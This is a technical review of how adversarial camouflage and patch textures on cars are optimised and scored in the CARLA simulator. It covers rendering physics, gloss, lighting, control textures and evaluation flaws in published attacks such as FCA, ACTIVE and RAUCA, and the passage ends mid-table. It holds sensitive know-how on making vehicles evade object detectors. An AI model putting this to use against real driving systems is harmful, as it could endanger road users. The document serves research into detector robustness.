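# Material, Lighting and Weathering Realism of Adversarial Textures in Driving Simulators

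## How an adversarial texture becomes pixels in a driving simulator

An adversarial texture is a surface pattern optimised to make a computer vision model miss or misread the object carrying it. On a vehicle, the texture can be camouflage that covers most of the body, usually as printed vinyl, or a patch that covers a small flat area, such as a bonnet sticker or roof decal. The model under attack is usually an object detector, the part of a driving system that finds cars, pedestrians and signs in a camera image.

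A detector turns an image into a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a class label such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold, commonly 0.5. A texture can fool the detector by lowering the score until the box is discarded, by changing the label, or by shifting the box so far off the car that it no longer counts as a correct detection. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes detectors as harder targets than classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. One reason is that a detector also uses context, such as where objects stand relative to one another.

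The same survey splits a physical attack into four steps: compute the pattern, manufacture it, photograph it, and feed the photographs to the model. The two middle steps are slow for cars. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang et al., 2026) compared nine camouflages, testing each under six weather settings, at four distances, from ten camera pitches and from eighteen positions around the car, for a total of 4,320 images per camouflage. Doing this outdoors with nine wrapped cars would be impractical. The physical test in *R-PGA* used a 1:24 toy car, and *RAUCA* (2024), an earlier camouflage paper, used 1:12 models.

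So researchers render the car instead, most often in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the commercial game engine Unreal Engine. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) relied on CARLA's simple programming calls for changing the environment, the camera and the vehicle's texture. CARLA's *release 0.9.13* (2021) let users swap textures while the simulation runs, and listed adversarial attacks among the uses. MattRoweEAIF (2024), in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, announced a move from Unreal Engine 4.26 to 5.5, which brought in the newer Lumen lighting system. CARLA still maintains the 4.26 line as well, and MattRoweEAIF (2025), in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, announced further upgrades to it. Knowing that an image was rendered in CARLA is therefore not enough to tell which lighting code computed it.

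### From a texture value to a confidence score

A point in a pale stripe on a car door might have an albedo of 0.60. Albedo is the fraction of light that a surface scatters back in each colour channel. It describes the surface's colour independently of the lighting.

The point starts as a pixel in a flat image, perhaps 2048 × 2048 pixels. Under the usual sRGB encoding, an albedo of 0.60 becomes the integer 203 on a scale of 0 to 255. The example code in CARLA's *Change textures through the API* loops over such an image, copies the red, green and blue integers of every pixel, and writes them into the object's "Diffuse" slot. CARLA's *MaterialParameter.h* lists three other slots, one for fine surface relief, one for glowing parts, and one that combines roughness, metallic character and two further properties. A call that fills only the Diffuse slot doesn't change roughness, so the adversarial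 pattern keeps the object's existing gloss, which can be considerable. The car paint that CARLA's *Content authoring* describes, for example, has a clear coat, metallic flakes, dust and the faint ripple known as orange peel.

Next the engine has to find where on the car the pixel goes. The car is a mesh of small triangles, and each corner has a pair of coordinates, u and v, that point to a place in the flat image. The full set of these coordinates is the UV map, or unwrap, and a texture displays correctly only with the unwrap its designers assumed. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch with the Audi e-tron, a common test car in this literature. CARLA's unwrap mirrors the left side of the car onto the right, so a stripe on one door appears on both. The published camouflages they wanted to test assume that every panel has its own region, so they display incorrectly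 on the mirrored unwrap. The team had to transfer the expected coordinates onto the mesh, triangle by triangle, before comparing them. Other methods avoid a full unwrap and repeat a small square pattern across the car's body. This is convenient in software, but *RAUCA* notes that people can't paste such a square directly onto a model car as they can a printed UV map.

Then comes shading, the computation of how much light leaves the point towards the camera. Lou and colleagues write it in the standard form, the rendering equation:

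$$L_o(\omega_o, x) = \int_\Omega f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o, x)\, L_i(\omega_i, x)\, (\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

The radiance L_o that the camera receives from a surface point *x* is the sum of the light reflected towards it from all directions in the hemisphere Ω above the surface. Each direction ω_i contributes its incoming light L_i, multiplied by two factors. The first is the cosine of the light's angle to the surface normal *n*, because slanting light spreads over a larger area. The second is f_r, the bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF), which gives how much of the light from that direction leaves towards the camera in direction ω_o.

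All the material's character sits in the BRDF. The simplest choice is a constant, which describes an ideally matt surface that looks the same from every angle. This is diffuse, or Lambertian, reflection. For an albedo ρ the constant is ρ/π, it moves outside the integral, and what stays inside is the irradiance E, the total light falling on the surface:

$$L_o = \frac{\rho}{\pi} \int_\Omega L_i\, (\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i = \frac{\rho E}{\pi}$$

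The formula divides by π because the cosine factor integrates to π over the hemisphere. The total outgoing light is then ρE, so a surface with albedo 1 reflects all the light it receives.

The camera model then converts radiance into a stored pixel, normally by applying the sRGB curve again. Phute and colleagues found that Unreal applies the curve automatically on Windows but saves linear values on a Linux server without a display, unless the user forces the conversion.

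If Unreal renders the whole scene, car and street come out together. Many attack pipelines instead render the car separately and paste it onto a background, a step called compositing. With a mask M that is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, the image that reaches the detector is

$$I = M \odot I_{\text{car}} + (1 - M) \odot I_{\text{background}}$$

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. They do this because Unreal is not differentiable: it gives no information on how each output pixel would change with each texture value, and gradient descent needs that. A differentiable renderer supplies it. In *R-PGA* the loss is the confidence of whichever box best overlaps the real car. The program traces that number back through the detector, the composite and the shading to the albedo of our point on the door, nudges the albedo in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats for 20,000 iterations.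 It optimises only the albedo.

A texture is therefore often tested in a different renderer from the one used to create it, and this can change the result. FCA, a full-body camouflage, evaded detection in its own pipeline, but when *ACTIVE* (2023) rendered it in Unreal Engine 4, the detector found the car with a high score.

### Two stripes under a changing light

Suppose the door carries a dark stripe of albedo 0.05 beside the pale one of 0.60, and suppose both are purely diffuse. Pick units in which sunlight gives E/π = 100. The camera receives 5 from the dark stripe and 60 from the pale one. A cloud cuts the light to a fifth, and the values become 1 and 12. A common measure of relative contrast is the difference divided by the sum:

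$$C = \frac{60 - 5}{60 + 5} = \frac{12 - 1}{12 + 1} \approx 0.85$$

E cancels, so the contrast stays at 0.85 in any light that falls equally on both stripes. Coloured light scales each colour channel by its own factor, but both stripes share that factor, so the contrast within each channel stays the same. The camera's sRGB encoding reduces a 12:1 ratio in light to between 3:1 and 4:1 in stored pixel values. This ratio varies slightly with brightness because the sRGB curve is not an exact power law. Sensor noise in very dim light and overexposure in very bright light can still spoil the pattern.

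If a renderer treats the car as diffuse and lights it evenly, a change in brightness leaves the adversarial pattern nearly intact, so an attack that survives the change is only weak evidence of robustness. Such a renderer leaves out the changes that might damage the pattern, which fall into four kinds according to how they affect ρE/π.

- Some add light. Gloss puts a reflection of the sky on top of the diffuse colour. If it adds as much as a surface of albedo 0.10 would scatter, the stripes behave like 0.15 and 0.70, and the contrast drops to 0.65. Fog also adds light to both stripes, although there the air supplies it, and dims what comes from the car.
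- Some scale light unevenly. A shadow edge that leaves the pale stripe with a quarter of its light brings the contrast down to 0.50. The same shadow on the dark stripe raises it to 0.96, so the sign of the effect depends on where the edge falls.
- Some change the albedo. A printer has a limited gamut, the set of colours it can reproduce. If its darkest ink comes out at 0.10 where the design asked for 0.05, the contrast is 0.71 in every light. Dirt and fading belong here too, except that they go on changing after installation.
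- Some change the surface itself. A film of water alters both the diffuse colour and the reflection, and wear can take the stripe off altogether. No adjustment to one term of the equation covers these.

The numbers come from arithmetic and don't measure how detectors respond. A detector may tolerate a contrast of 0.65, but finding out would take an experiment.

### Optimising for many conditions, and scoring the result

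A texture tuned to one picture tends to fail in the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Wei and colleagues trace to work by Athalye and co-authors on 3D-printed objects. Instead of minimising the detector's score in one image, EOT minimises the average over randomly drawn conditions *c*:

$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\, \mathcal{L}(T, c)\, \right]$$

Here T is the texture, L is the loss (low when the attack works), and *c* may include camera position, distance, lighting and image noise. EOT prepares a texture for the range of conditions the designer sampled, which is often modest. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, rotated patches by up to 20° and multiplied their brightness by 0.9 to 1.1. Such multiplication leaves the two stripes at 0.85. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical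 Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, went further by varying contrast between 0.8 and 1.2, shifting pixel intensities by up to 0.1, adding noise, and overlaying synthetic rain, snow and fog. Lou and colleagues object separately that a good average can hide particular angles and lighting conditions where the attack reliably fails.

Two scores dominate the results. The first is AP@0.5, average precision at 50% overlap. A detector's box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Average precision summarises, over all confidence thresholds, how many of the reported boxes are correct and how many of the real cars they find. It runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means a stronger attack. Even an unaltered car seldom scores 1. In *R-PGA*'s simulated test set, it scored 0.61 on average across six detectors.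 FCA lowered the score to 0.48, which looks like a fairly weak attack when measured from 0.61 rather than from 1.

The second is attack success rate (ASR), which Wei and colleagues define as the share of cases that the model gets right without the texture and wrong with it. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead counts a success whenever the texture brings the detector's confidence below 50%. Other papers count every frame without a detection, which assumes that the detector would otherwise have found the car. But when Phute and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack algorithm, the detector missed the object without any attack in 14 of them.

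### Why an attack needs a control texture

A detector may miss a car covered in an adversarial texture simply because the car looks strange, and even a correct before-and-after comparison can't separate this effect from that of the optimisation. A control texture, meaning a plain, random or otherwise unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place, can separate them. The effect of the optimisation is the difference between the results for the optimised pattern and those for the control.

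Phute and colleagues rendered the e-tron in stock paint, random noise and three published camouflages, then ran DETR, a widely used detector, on the images. The values below are average precision at 50% overlap from a fixed camera.

| Texture | Clear noon | Dusk | Night | Light rain | Heavy rain | Light fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
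| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At night, CAMOU evades the detector far better than stock paint, but random noise does just as well, so the result is no evidence for CAMOU's pattern. At noon, noise has no effect, so RAUCA's score of zero is evidence for its pattern. FCA beats noise in light fog but does worse than noise in light rain. The test used one car, one noise texture and one detector that none of the three camouflages had trained against, so the exact figures may not hold in other setups. But the noise control's own score varies from 1.00 to 0.00 with the weather, so a control measured at noon cannot replace one measured at dusk.

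The simplest control for a patch is a grey square, which tests whether covering part of the object is enough to make the detector fail. Liang and colleagues build this control into their metric by counting a patch's successes only on images where the model still detects the person behind a grey square of the same size. They point out that raw ASR penalises the most precise models most, because their tight boxes lose overlap when anything covers the middle of the target. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests grey, white and random-noise patches, and *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses a black screen and random noise. The neatest control is in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), which photographed its best printed patch upside down. The inverted patch performed poorly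 even though its colours, ink and paper were the same, so the detector's failures depended on the specific arrangement of the pattern.

On a real car, the control should also have the same surface material as the adversarial texture. Stock paint has a clear coat, and printed vinyl may be duller or shinier, so comparing a wrapped car with a bare one mixes the effect of the pattern with that of the surface. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) photographed a full-size Audi in normal paint, in an earlier camouflage called CNCA and in its own camouflage. It did not include an unoptimised wrap, so the comparison cannot show how much of any drop from the painted car came from the pattern and how much from the vinyl.

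## Which appearance effects each kind of attack renderer keeps or drops

CARLA's engine, Unreal, computes highlights, reflections and shadows for a car with an adversarial texture just as it does for a plain one. The common objection that simulators treat such a texture as an ideal diffuse image is therefore wrong about CARLA, but it does apply to some of the renderers that researchers use to optimise their textures.

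Either the optimising renderer or the scoring engine can therefore omit an appearance effect such as gloss. If the optimising renderer omits gloss, gradient descent doesn't correct for it, and the attack may end up weaker than it could have been. If the scoring engine omits gloss, the score may be wrong, and the size of the error can't be determined from the score alone. A paper that mentions CARLA may have used it for scoring, for optimisation, or only for the street behind the car.

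### Pasting over a placeholder

The simplest design suits flat patches. The simulator renders a scene with a rectangle in one strong colour, often green, where the patch will go. A program then finds the rectangle's corners in the finished frame and overwrites the rectangle with the patch image, warped to match its position and perspective. Because the warp is differentiable, gradients reach the patch without passing through a 3D renderer.

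Replacing the rectangle also removes everything the engine rendered on or in front of it, such as the shadow of a lamp post, the reflection of the sky, or raindrops between the rectangle and the camera. Without further correction, a white area of the patch is as bright at midnight as at noon. This is cruder than treating the patch as diffuse, since a diffuse surface would at least darken at night.

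The rectangle's own pixels hold some of the missing information. For a fixed camera, light and material, the light that reaches the camera in each colour channel is roughly

$$p = a\rho + b$$

where ρ is the albedo, *a* is the diffuse light that the surface would return if its albedo were 1, and *b* is the light that reflects off the surface without picking up the texture's colour. Gloss goes into *b*. Suppose a grey rectangle of albedo 0.5 gives *p* = 60. Perhaps *a* is 100 and *b* is 10, in which case the pale and dark stripes of the earlier example (albedo 0.60 and 0.05) would give 70 and 15, a contrast of 0.65. Or perhaps *a* is 120 and *b* is zero, in which case they would give 72 and 6, a contrast of 0.85. The grey rectangle looks the same either way.

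Rendering the frame again with a different shade of grey gives a second equation, which is enough to solve for both values. Pure green is a poor choice because its albedo in red and blue is close to zero, so its pixels barely record how much red and blue light arrived.

### A mesh renderer with its own light: DAS and FCA

Camouflage on a curved body needs a real 3D renderer, and for several years the usual one came from Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*. They built it for tasks such as reconstructing a 3D shape from a single photograph, where realistic light mattered little. Their contribution was an approximate gradient for the step that turns triangles into pixels. For light they used one short formula:

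$$I'_j = \left(l^a + (n^d \cdot n_j)\, l^d\right) I_j$$

The renderer multiplies the texture colour *I_j* by the sum of an ambient intensity *l^a*, which is equal everywhere, and a directional intensity *l^d*, which depends on the angle between the light's direction *n^d* and the surface normal *n_j*. The formula doesn't include the camera's position, so highlights can't move across the bonnet as the camera moves. It also doesn't account for objects between the light and the surface, so there are no cast shadows. Two stripes on the same flat panel always get the same multiplier, so their contrast stays at 0.85 whatever the settings. *MeshAdv* (2018), an early attack that used this renderer, states that it assumes Lambertian surfaces and ignores shadows and light bouncing between surfaces.

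The common objection is accurate for this renderer. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used a "neural renderer" for DAS, a camouflage that covers part of the car and is meant to draw a network's attention away from the car. The paper doesn't name the renderer, but the papers on two later camouflages, DTA and ACTIVE, identify it as Kato and colleagues'. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) extended the texture to the whole body apart from glass, tyres and lights.

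In FCA, the renderer takes the car's mesh, the texture and the camera position, and returns an image of the car on an empty background. A second network finds the original car in a CARLA frame, and the program replaces it with the rendered one using the mask formula from the previous section. This keeps the original car's shadow on the road, which lies outside the mask, but removes shadows that fell on the car itself, such as a tree's shadow across the bonnet.

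The mesh renderer uses no information about the car's surroundings, so a car under a bridge looks the same as one in an open square. In a later system built on the same renderer, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, 2024) therefore rendered the car once for each camera pose and colour and reused the image at every location in the simulated town. Together with a second shortcut, this cut one round of network training from 120 minutes to 9.

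DAS and FCA used the same 15,500 CARLA images, 12,500 for optimisation and 3,000 for testing. FCA reduced the share of cars that the YOLOv5 detector found correctly from 92% to 32%, but in those test images CARLA drew the street and the mesh renderer drew the car. To test viewing angles and distances, FCA removed the street too and ran the detector on renderings of the car alone. Neither test measured the effect of gloss or how the texture looks in Unreal Engine 4, where, as mentioned earlier, the detector found the car.

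FCA had some success on a physical object. Wang, Jiang and colleagues printed the camouflage on an office laser printer, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 phone photographs. Correct detections by Faster R-CNN, another common detector, fell from 89% on the plain toy to 24% on the camouflaged one. Laser prints are usually much duller than a car's clear coat, so the toy's surface may have been close to the one the mesh renderer models. The test did not include an unoptimised print as a control.

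### Learning the engine's colours: DTA and ACTIVE

*DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) kept Unreal's lighting by training a network to imitate it. The network takes Unreal's rendering of the car in one flat colour, with the background removed, and produces four maps, each holding a value for every pixel and colour channel. The program then applies these maps to a second image, which shows the new texture in position but without lighting. It subtracts the first map, adds the second, multiplies by the third and adds the fourth. The output approximates what Unreal would have drawn with the new texture on the car, and every step is differentiable.

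The training images came from 75 places in one CARLA town, with the car in 50 random flat colours at each camera pose. Training compared the network's output with Unreal's rendering of the same view in the requested colour.

*ACTIVE* simplified this design by dropping the first two maps as redundant and keeping only the multiplier and the final adder, giving *aρ + b* with learned values of *a* and *b*. It also cut the training colours from 50 to nine: black, white, grey and the six fully saturated colours. The similarity to Unreal's own output barely changed, at 0.985 compared with 0.986 before, on a scale where 1 means identical.

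Because the adder can hold a highlight or a reflection of the sky, this design can keep gloss, which the mesh renderer cannot. The adder also restores the parts of the car that the texture doesn't cover, such as windows, tyres and number plate. Shadows on the body go mainly into the multiplier. Even so, the copy is imperfect for several reasons:

- A single reference image leaves *a* and *b* ambiguous, just as the grey rectangle did. The network has to resolve this from regularities in its training images, such as where highlights usually fall on a car. Suryanto and colleagues got lower errors when the reference car always had the same colour, which makes sense, since a varying colour adds a third unknown.
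- The formula holds for light, but the network works on stored pixels, which the camera model has already put through the sRGB curve. Multiplication and addition then only approximate the true change.
- The accuracy tests used flat colours. DTA's best networks had a mean squared error of 0.00068, equivalent to about 7 levels on the 0–255 scale, and the error on the car itself is probably larger if the average includes the blank background. A test on flat colours also can't show whether fine detail in a pattern comes out correctly.
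- The network learns the finish of the cars in its reference images. A wrap with a different roughness would need new ones.

The attacks also differ in how they place the texture. DTA repeats a small square pattern and tilts it as a flat sheet to match the camera, which distorts it on curved panels. ACTIVE projects the pattern from three directions, choosing one for each point based on which way the surface faces. It also randomly changes the brightness, contrast and size of the finished image. A brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so it acts a little like an even layer of gloss over the whole frame.

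ACTIVE tested a better projection and random changes, separately and together. Averaged over several loss functions, YOLOv3's AP@0.5 for the car was 59% with neither, 46% with the better projection, 41% with the random changes and 24% with both. All versions used a renderer that imitates Unreal's light, so realistic light alone did not make a strong attack.

### A mesh renderer joined to a light extractor: RAUCA and CNCA

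*RAUCA* combines the two approaches. It uses Kato and colleagues' renderer to place the texture accurately and a network called the environment feature extractor to add the lighting. The extractor takes Unreal's image of a white car in the same position and returns two maps, again a multiplier and an adder. White panels can overexpose in strong sun, and an overexposed pixel no longer records how much light arrived. The average error within the car's outline was between 5.2 and 6.5 depending on distance, apparently on the 0–255 scale.

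RAUCA also includes the most direct test of whether the optimising renderer matters. It compares textures optimised with and without the extractor, once on images in CARLA's default weather and once on images covering 16 combinations of sun height and fog. The values are YOLOv3's AP@0.5 for the car.

| Images used for optimisation | Mesh renderer alone | Mesh renderer with extractor |
|---|---|---|
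| Default weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 combinations of sun and fog | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Training with varied weather strengthened the attack only when the renderer could show the weather's effects on the car. With the mesh renderer alone, it made the attack slightly weaker. The team suspects that the street grew dark or foggy while the lighting on the car stayed fixed, and that this mismatch pushed the optimisation in the wrong direction. If so, a paper's list of training weathers is of little use unless readers also know whether the renderer applied those conditions to the texture.

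In the extended version by Zhou and colleagues, the extractor still helped, lowering the average over six detectors from 0.201 to 0.091. Optimising the printable UV map directly, instead of converting to it afterwards, lowered the average slightly further, to 0.082. But the mesh renderer alone reached 0.078 on YOLOv3, compared with 0.64 in the first study.

Several things changed between the two studies, including the camera positions, the sun heights, the addition of ACTIVE's random image changes and the car's surface. Zhou and colleagues replaced the paint-like material with one meant to resemble a sticker, with metallic set to 0, specular to 0.1 and roughness to 0.4. Unreal multiplies the specular value by 0.08 to get the share of light that a non-metal reflects when viewed head-on, so the sticker reflects 0.8%. Unreal's default specular value of 0.5 gives 4%, which is also typical of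 plastics.

A surface that dull is close to the matt surface the mesh renderer assumes, so leaving out gloss should matter less. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the material change on its own, and the other changes may account for much of the improvement. Still, a printed wrap with ordinary plastic reflectivity would be shinier than their test car.

*CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides the rendering in the same way but uses different components. PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer, places the texture, and a network extracts the light from a reference image. The new element is the texture, which an image generator produces from a text prompt such as "colorful camouflage". The optimiser adjusts an extra input to the generator instead of editing pixels directly. CNCA scored an average of 0.495 over six detectors, against 0.504 for ACTIVE in the same test. Its training images, like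 RAUCA's, varied only the sun's height and the fog.

### Applying the texture inside Unreal

The remaining design gives the texture and a full material to the engine, which renders the whole frame. The output contains whatever Unreal can compute, including the car's shadow on the road and the street's shadows on the car. Unreal Engine 4 handles reflections less well, because it normally takes them from panoramas captured in advance at fixed points, supplemented by whatever is already on screen. A lorry passing outside the frame may therefore not appear in a glossy door.

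Suryanto and colleagues modified CARLA's code to change the car's texture. They used Unreal's world-aligned mapping, which repeats a pattern through space and ignores the car's UV map. For rival methods that produce patches, they used decals, which Unreal projects onto a surface like stickers. A decal can have its own roughness or keep the paint's, and they don't report which they chose.

An attacker can also optimise against the engine directly, even though it provides no gradient. CAMOU trains a second network to imitate rendering and detection together, and the attack in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* searches for a pattern with a genetic algorithm. When the ACTIVE team rebuilt both and tested them in Unreal Engine 4, YOLOv3's AP@0.5 was 59% for CAMOU and 58% for the genetic algorithm, compared with 60% for an unoptimised camouflage pattern and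 33% for DTA. In this comparison, a gradient through DTA's approximate renderer helped the attack far more than exact rendering without a gradient.

### What CARLA's controls reach

The combined texture slot, one of the four described earlier, holds roughness, metalness, glow and the darkening of crevices. None of the four slots sets the specular value or the clear coat, so a material like Zhou and colleagues' sticker has to be made in the Unreal editor.

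The weather interface in the 0.9 releases has 14 parameters. Most affect only the light and the air: cloud cover, the sun's two angles, three settings for fog and three for how the air scatters light. Wind and precipitation control the falling rain and its movement. The precipitation deposits parameter creates puddles on the road, always in the same places.

"Wetness" is harder to interpret because CARLA's Python reference states only that it affects the colour camera, without listing the materials that respond. The reference describes "dust storm" as a kind of weather and doesn't mention dust settling on cars. None of the four texture slots controls the dust layer in the stock car paint.

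A test with a name like "wet noon" may not show the camouflage wet. Zhou and colleagues tested their camouflage in 16 weathers that they had not used for optimisation, including wet roads, heavy rain and a dust storm. Their description of the sticker material lists no input for water or dirt. Unless they added one without reporting it, the camouflage could have stayed dry and clean in those images even when the road was wet.

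All of this applies to CARLA's 0.9 line, which runs on Unreal Engine 4. Five of the six camouflage methods here name Unreal Engine 4, and CNCA names only CARLA. CARLA 0.10.0 runs on Unreal Engine 5.5 and uses Lumen, which recomputes reflections and indirect light as the scene changes. The same texture with the same roughness can therefore look different in 0.10.0, and scores from the two lines are not interchangeable.

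### The designs compared

None of the six methods penalises colours outside the print gamut, the range a printer can reproduce, and Unreal accepts any colour that an image file can store. ACTIVE comes closest in form because it adapts the non-printability score, which penalises colours for straying from a list of printable ones. However, it replaces that list with the most common colours in the background, so that the car blends in.

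In the table, "approximated" means that a network copies the effect from a reference image or that the engine uses a simplified method. "Not stated" means that the papers or CARLA's documentation do not say whether the renderer keeps the effect. The first four rows describe how the car or patch looks during optimisation, and the last row describes rendering in CARLA on Unreal Engine 4.

| Design | Gloss | Reflected surroundings | Cast shadow | Print gamut | Wetness | Dirt | Ageing |
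|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted over a placeholder | absent | absent | absent; approximated if the program corrects brightness | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Mesh renderer with its own light (DAS, FCA) | absent | absent | absent on the car; FCA keeps the one on the road | absent | absent on the car | absent | absent |
| Network that learns the engine's colours (DTA, ACTIVE) | approximated | approximated | approximated | absent | not stated | not stated | absent |
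| Mesh renderer with a light extractor (RAUCA, CNCA) | approximated | approximated | approximated | absent | absent; training varied only sun and fog | not stated | absent |
| Texture applied inside Unreal Engine 4 | modelled; depends on the material's settings | approximated | modelled | absent | modelled as puddles on roads; not stated for vehicles | approximated by a dust layer in the stock paint | absent |

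## Gloss, reflected sky and glare on vinyl and paint

In the formula *p* = *aρ* + *b*, *b* stands for light that reaches the camera without picking up the texture's colour. On a car, most of it comes from a clear layer on top. Printed vinyl usually has a transparent laminate that protects the ink, and ordinary car paint has a clear coat over its coloured base coat. Some of the light that hits this layer reflects off its top surface and keeps its colour. The rest passes through to the ink or pigment, which absorbs part of it and scatters the remainder back in the texture's colours.

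### How much the clear layer reflects

The Fresnel equations give the fraction of light that bounces off the top face. They need only the angle of the light and the refractive index *n* of the layer, a measure of how much it slows light. For most clear plastics *n* is about 1.5. Light that arrives at an angle θ from the surface normal bends to a smaller angle θ_t inside the layer, where sin θ = *n* sin θ_t. For unpolarised light the reflected fraction is

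$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{\cos\theta - n\cos\theta_t}{\cos\theta + n\cos\theta_t}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{n\cos\theta - \cos\theta_t}{n\cos\theta + \cos\theta_t}\right)^2\right]$$

Head-on, both terms equal ((1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1))², so the layer reflects 4%. At 75° the terms are 0.40 and 0.11, and the layer reflects about 25%. Renderers usually use a cheaper formula, Schlick's approximation, which starts from the head-on value *F*₀:

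$$F \approx F_0 + (1 - F_0)(1 - \cos\theta)^5$$

It also gives 25% at 75°, so the approximation costs very little here.

A camera 15° above the horizontal sees a level roof or bonnet at 75° from the surface normal. *ACTIVE* optimised its camouflage on images with that camera pitch. A camera in a following car sees the roof at an even flatter angle. It sees the tailgate almost head-on, and the tailgate reflects the road and traffic behind the camera more than the sky. The same wrap can therefore lose much of its pattern on the bonnet but very little on the back.

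Aerial attacks have an easier viewing geometry because a clear laminate reflects less light when seen from directly above. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) optimised roof decals for cameras within 8° of straight down, where the laminate reflects 4% of the light, and evaluated them out to 70°, where it would reflect about 17%. The optimisation included a randomly drawn specular response for the decal, along with variations in ink, substrate and lighting. But the main comparison changed only the set of available inks, so it doesn't measure the effect of gloss.

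### Where the reflected light goes

The Fresnel equations give the amount of reflected light for a perfectly smooth surface. Real surfaces have fine bumps that spread the reflection out. The microfacet model treats the surface as a crowd of tiny mirrors, each too small to see, tilted in slightly different directions. Its BRDF adds a mirror-like part to the diffuse part:

$$f_r = \frac{\rho}{\pi} + \frac{D\,F\,G}{4\,(n\cdot\omega_i)(n\cdot\omega_o)}$$

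In this formula *n* is the surface normal again. *F* is the Fresnel fraction, *G* accounts for tiny mirrors that block one another, and *D* gives the share of them tilted just right to send light from ω_i to ω_o. That tilt is the direction *h* halfway between the two. A common choice for *D*, known as GGX, is

$$D(h) = \frac{\alpha^2}{\pi\left[(n\cdot h)^2(\alpha^2 - 1) + 1\right]^2}, \qquad \alpha = r^2$$

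where *r* is the roughness, from 0 to 1. Its peak value is 1/(πα²). Going from a roughness of 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies α by 16 and makes the peak 256 times lower. The reflection also becomes much wider: its brightness falls to half at about 0.7° from the mirror direction in the first case and about 12° in the second.

A matte film still reflects light, but it blends light from a large region of the surroundings, whereas a gloss film shows a sharp image. Under an evenly grey sky, the two add roughly the same amount of light to the texture, except at very shallow angles. Under a bright sky with dark buildings nearby, the matte film adds a moderate amount nearly everywhere, while the gloss film adds a lot in some places and almost nothing in others. Roughness can also change after installation, because a layer of water smooths a matte surface and weathering dulls a glossy one.

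Lou and colleagues use the Disney version of the microfacet model, which has a metallic value as well as a roughness. One of their ablations removes this material modelling from the optimiser. As the metallic value rises from 0 to 1, the diffuse part disappears and the mirror-like part takes on the texture's colour. On a fully metallic surface, the dark stripe would reflect 5% of the sky head-on and the pale one 60%, which keeps their contrast at 0.85. The shape of the reflected scene harms the pattern instead, because the outline of a building adds edges that the attacker didn't design. A clear coat over the metal would still add its own uncoloured reflection.

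Manufacturers usually describe finish in gloss units. A gloss meter shines light at the sample from a fixed angle, often 60°, and compares the mirror reflection with that of polished black glass, which is assigned 100 units. A single reading can't determine both the strength and the width of the reflection, so it doesn't convert directly into a roughness value. Determining both would take brightness measurements from many directions. The calculation below avoids the need for them by assuming a perfectly smooth film.

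Refractive index can also serve as a check on whether a simulated material is realistic. The sticker that Zhou and colleagues made for Unreal reflects 0.8% of the light that hits it head-on, which corresponds to an index of about 1.2, lower than that of any ordinary solid plastic.

### Two stripes under a reflected sky

Take the stripes with albedos of 0.05 and 0.60 and put them on a bonnet under a smooth laminate. Treat the albedos as those of the finished print, laminate included. In sunlight of 80,000 lux, the diffuse formula ρE/π gives about 1,270 cd/m² for the dark stripe and 15,280 for the pale one. (Candelas per square metre, cd/m², measure how bright a surface looks from a given direction.) If the bonnet mirrors a patch of sky at 8,000 cd/m² and the camera views it at 75°, the reflection adds about 2,000 to both. The contrast falls from 0.85 to

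$$C = \frac{17{,}280 - 3{,}270}{17{,}280 + 3{,}270} \approx 0.68$$

If the car is parked beside a tall building that blocks the sun and more than half of the sky, the illuminance is 10,000 lux. The diffuse values drop to 160 and 1,910, but the bonnet still mirrors the same bright patch of sky, which adds 2,000 to each. The stripes then total 2,160 and 3,910, and the contrast is 0.29.

The general formula shows what matters:

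$$C = \frac{\rho_2 - \rho_1}{\rho_2 + \rho_1 + 2\rho_g}, \qquad \rho_g = \frac{\pi F L_{\text{sky}}}{E}$$

ρ_g is the albedo that would scatter as much light as the gloss reflects. It is 0.08 in the sun and 0.63 in the shade, so in the shade the reflection is brighter than the pale stripe. Brightening the whole scene changes neither ρ_g nor the contrast, because *L*_sky and *E* rise in proportion. Contrast falls when the panel reflects something very bright relative to the light falling on the panel.

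| Viewing angle from the normal | Light reflected | Contrast in 80,000 lux | Contrast in 10,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
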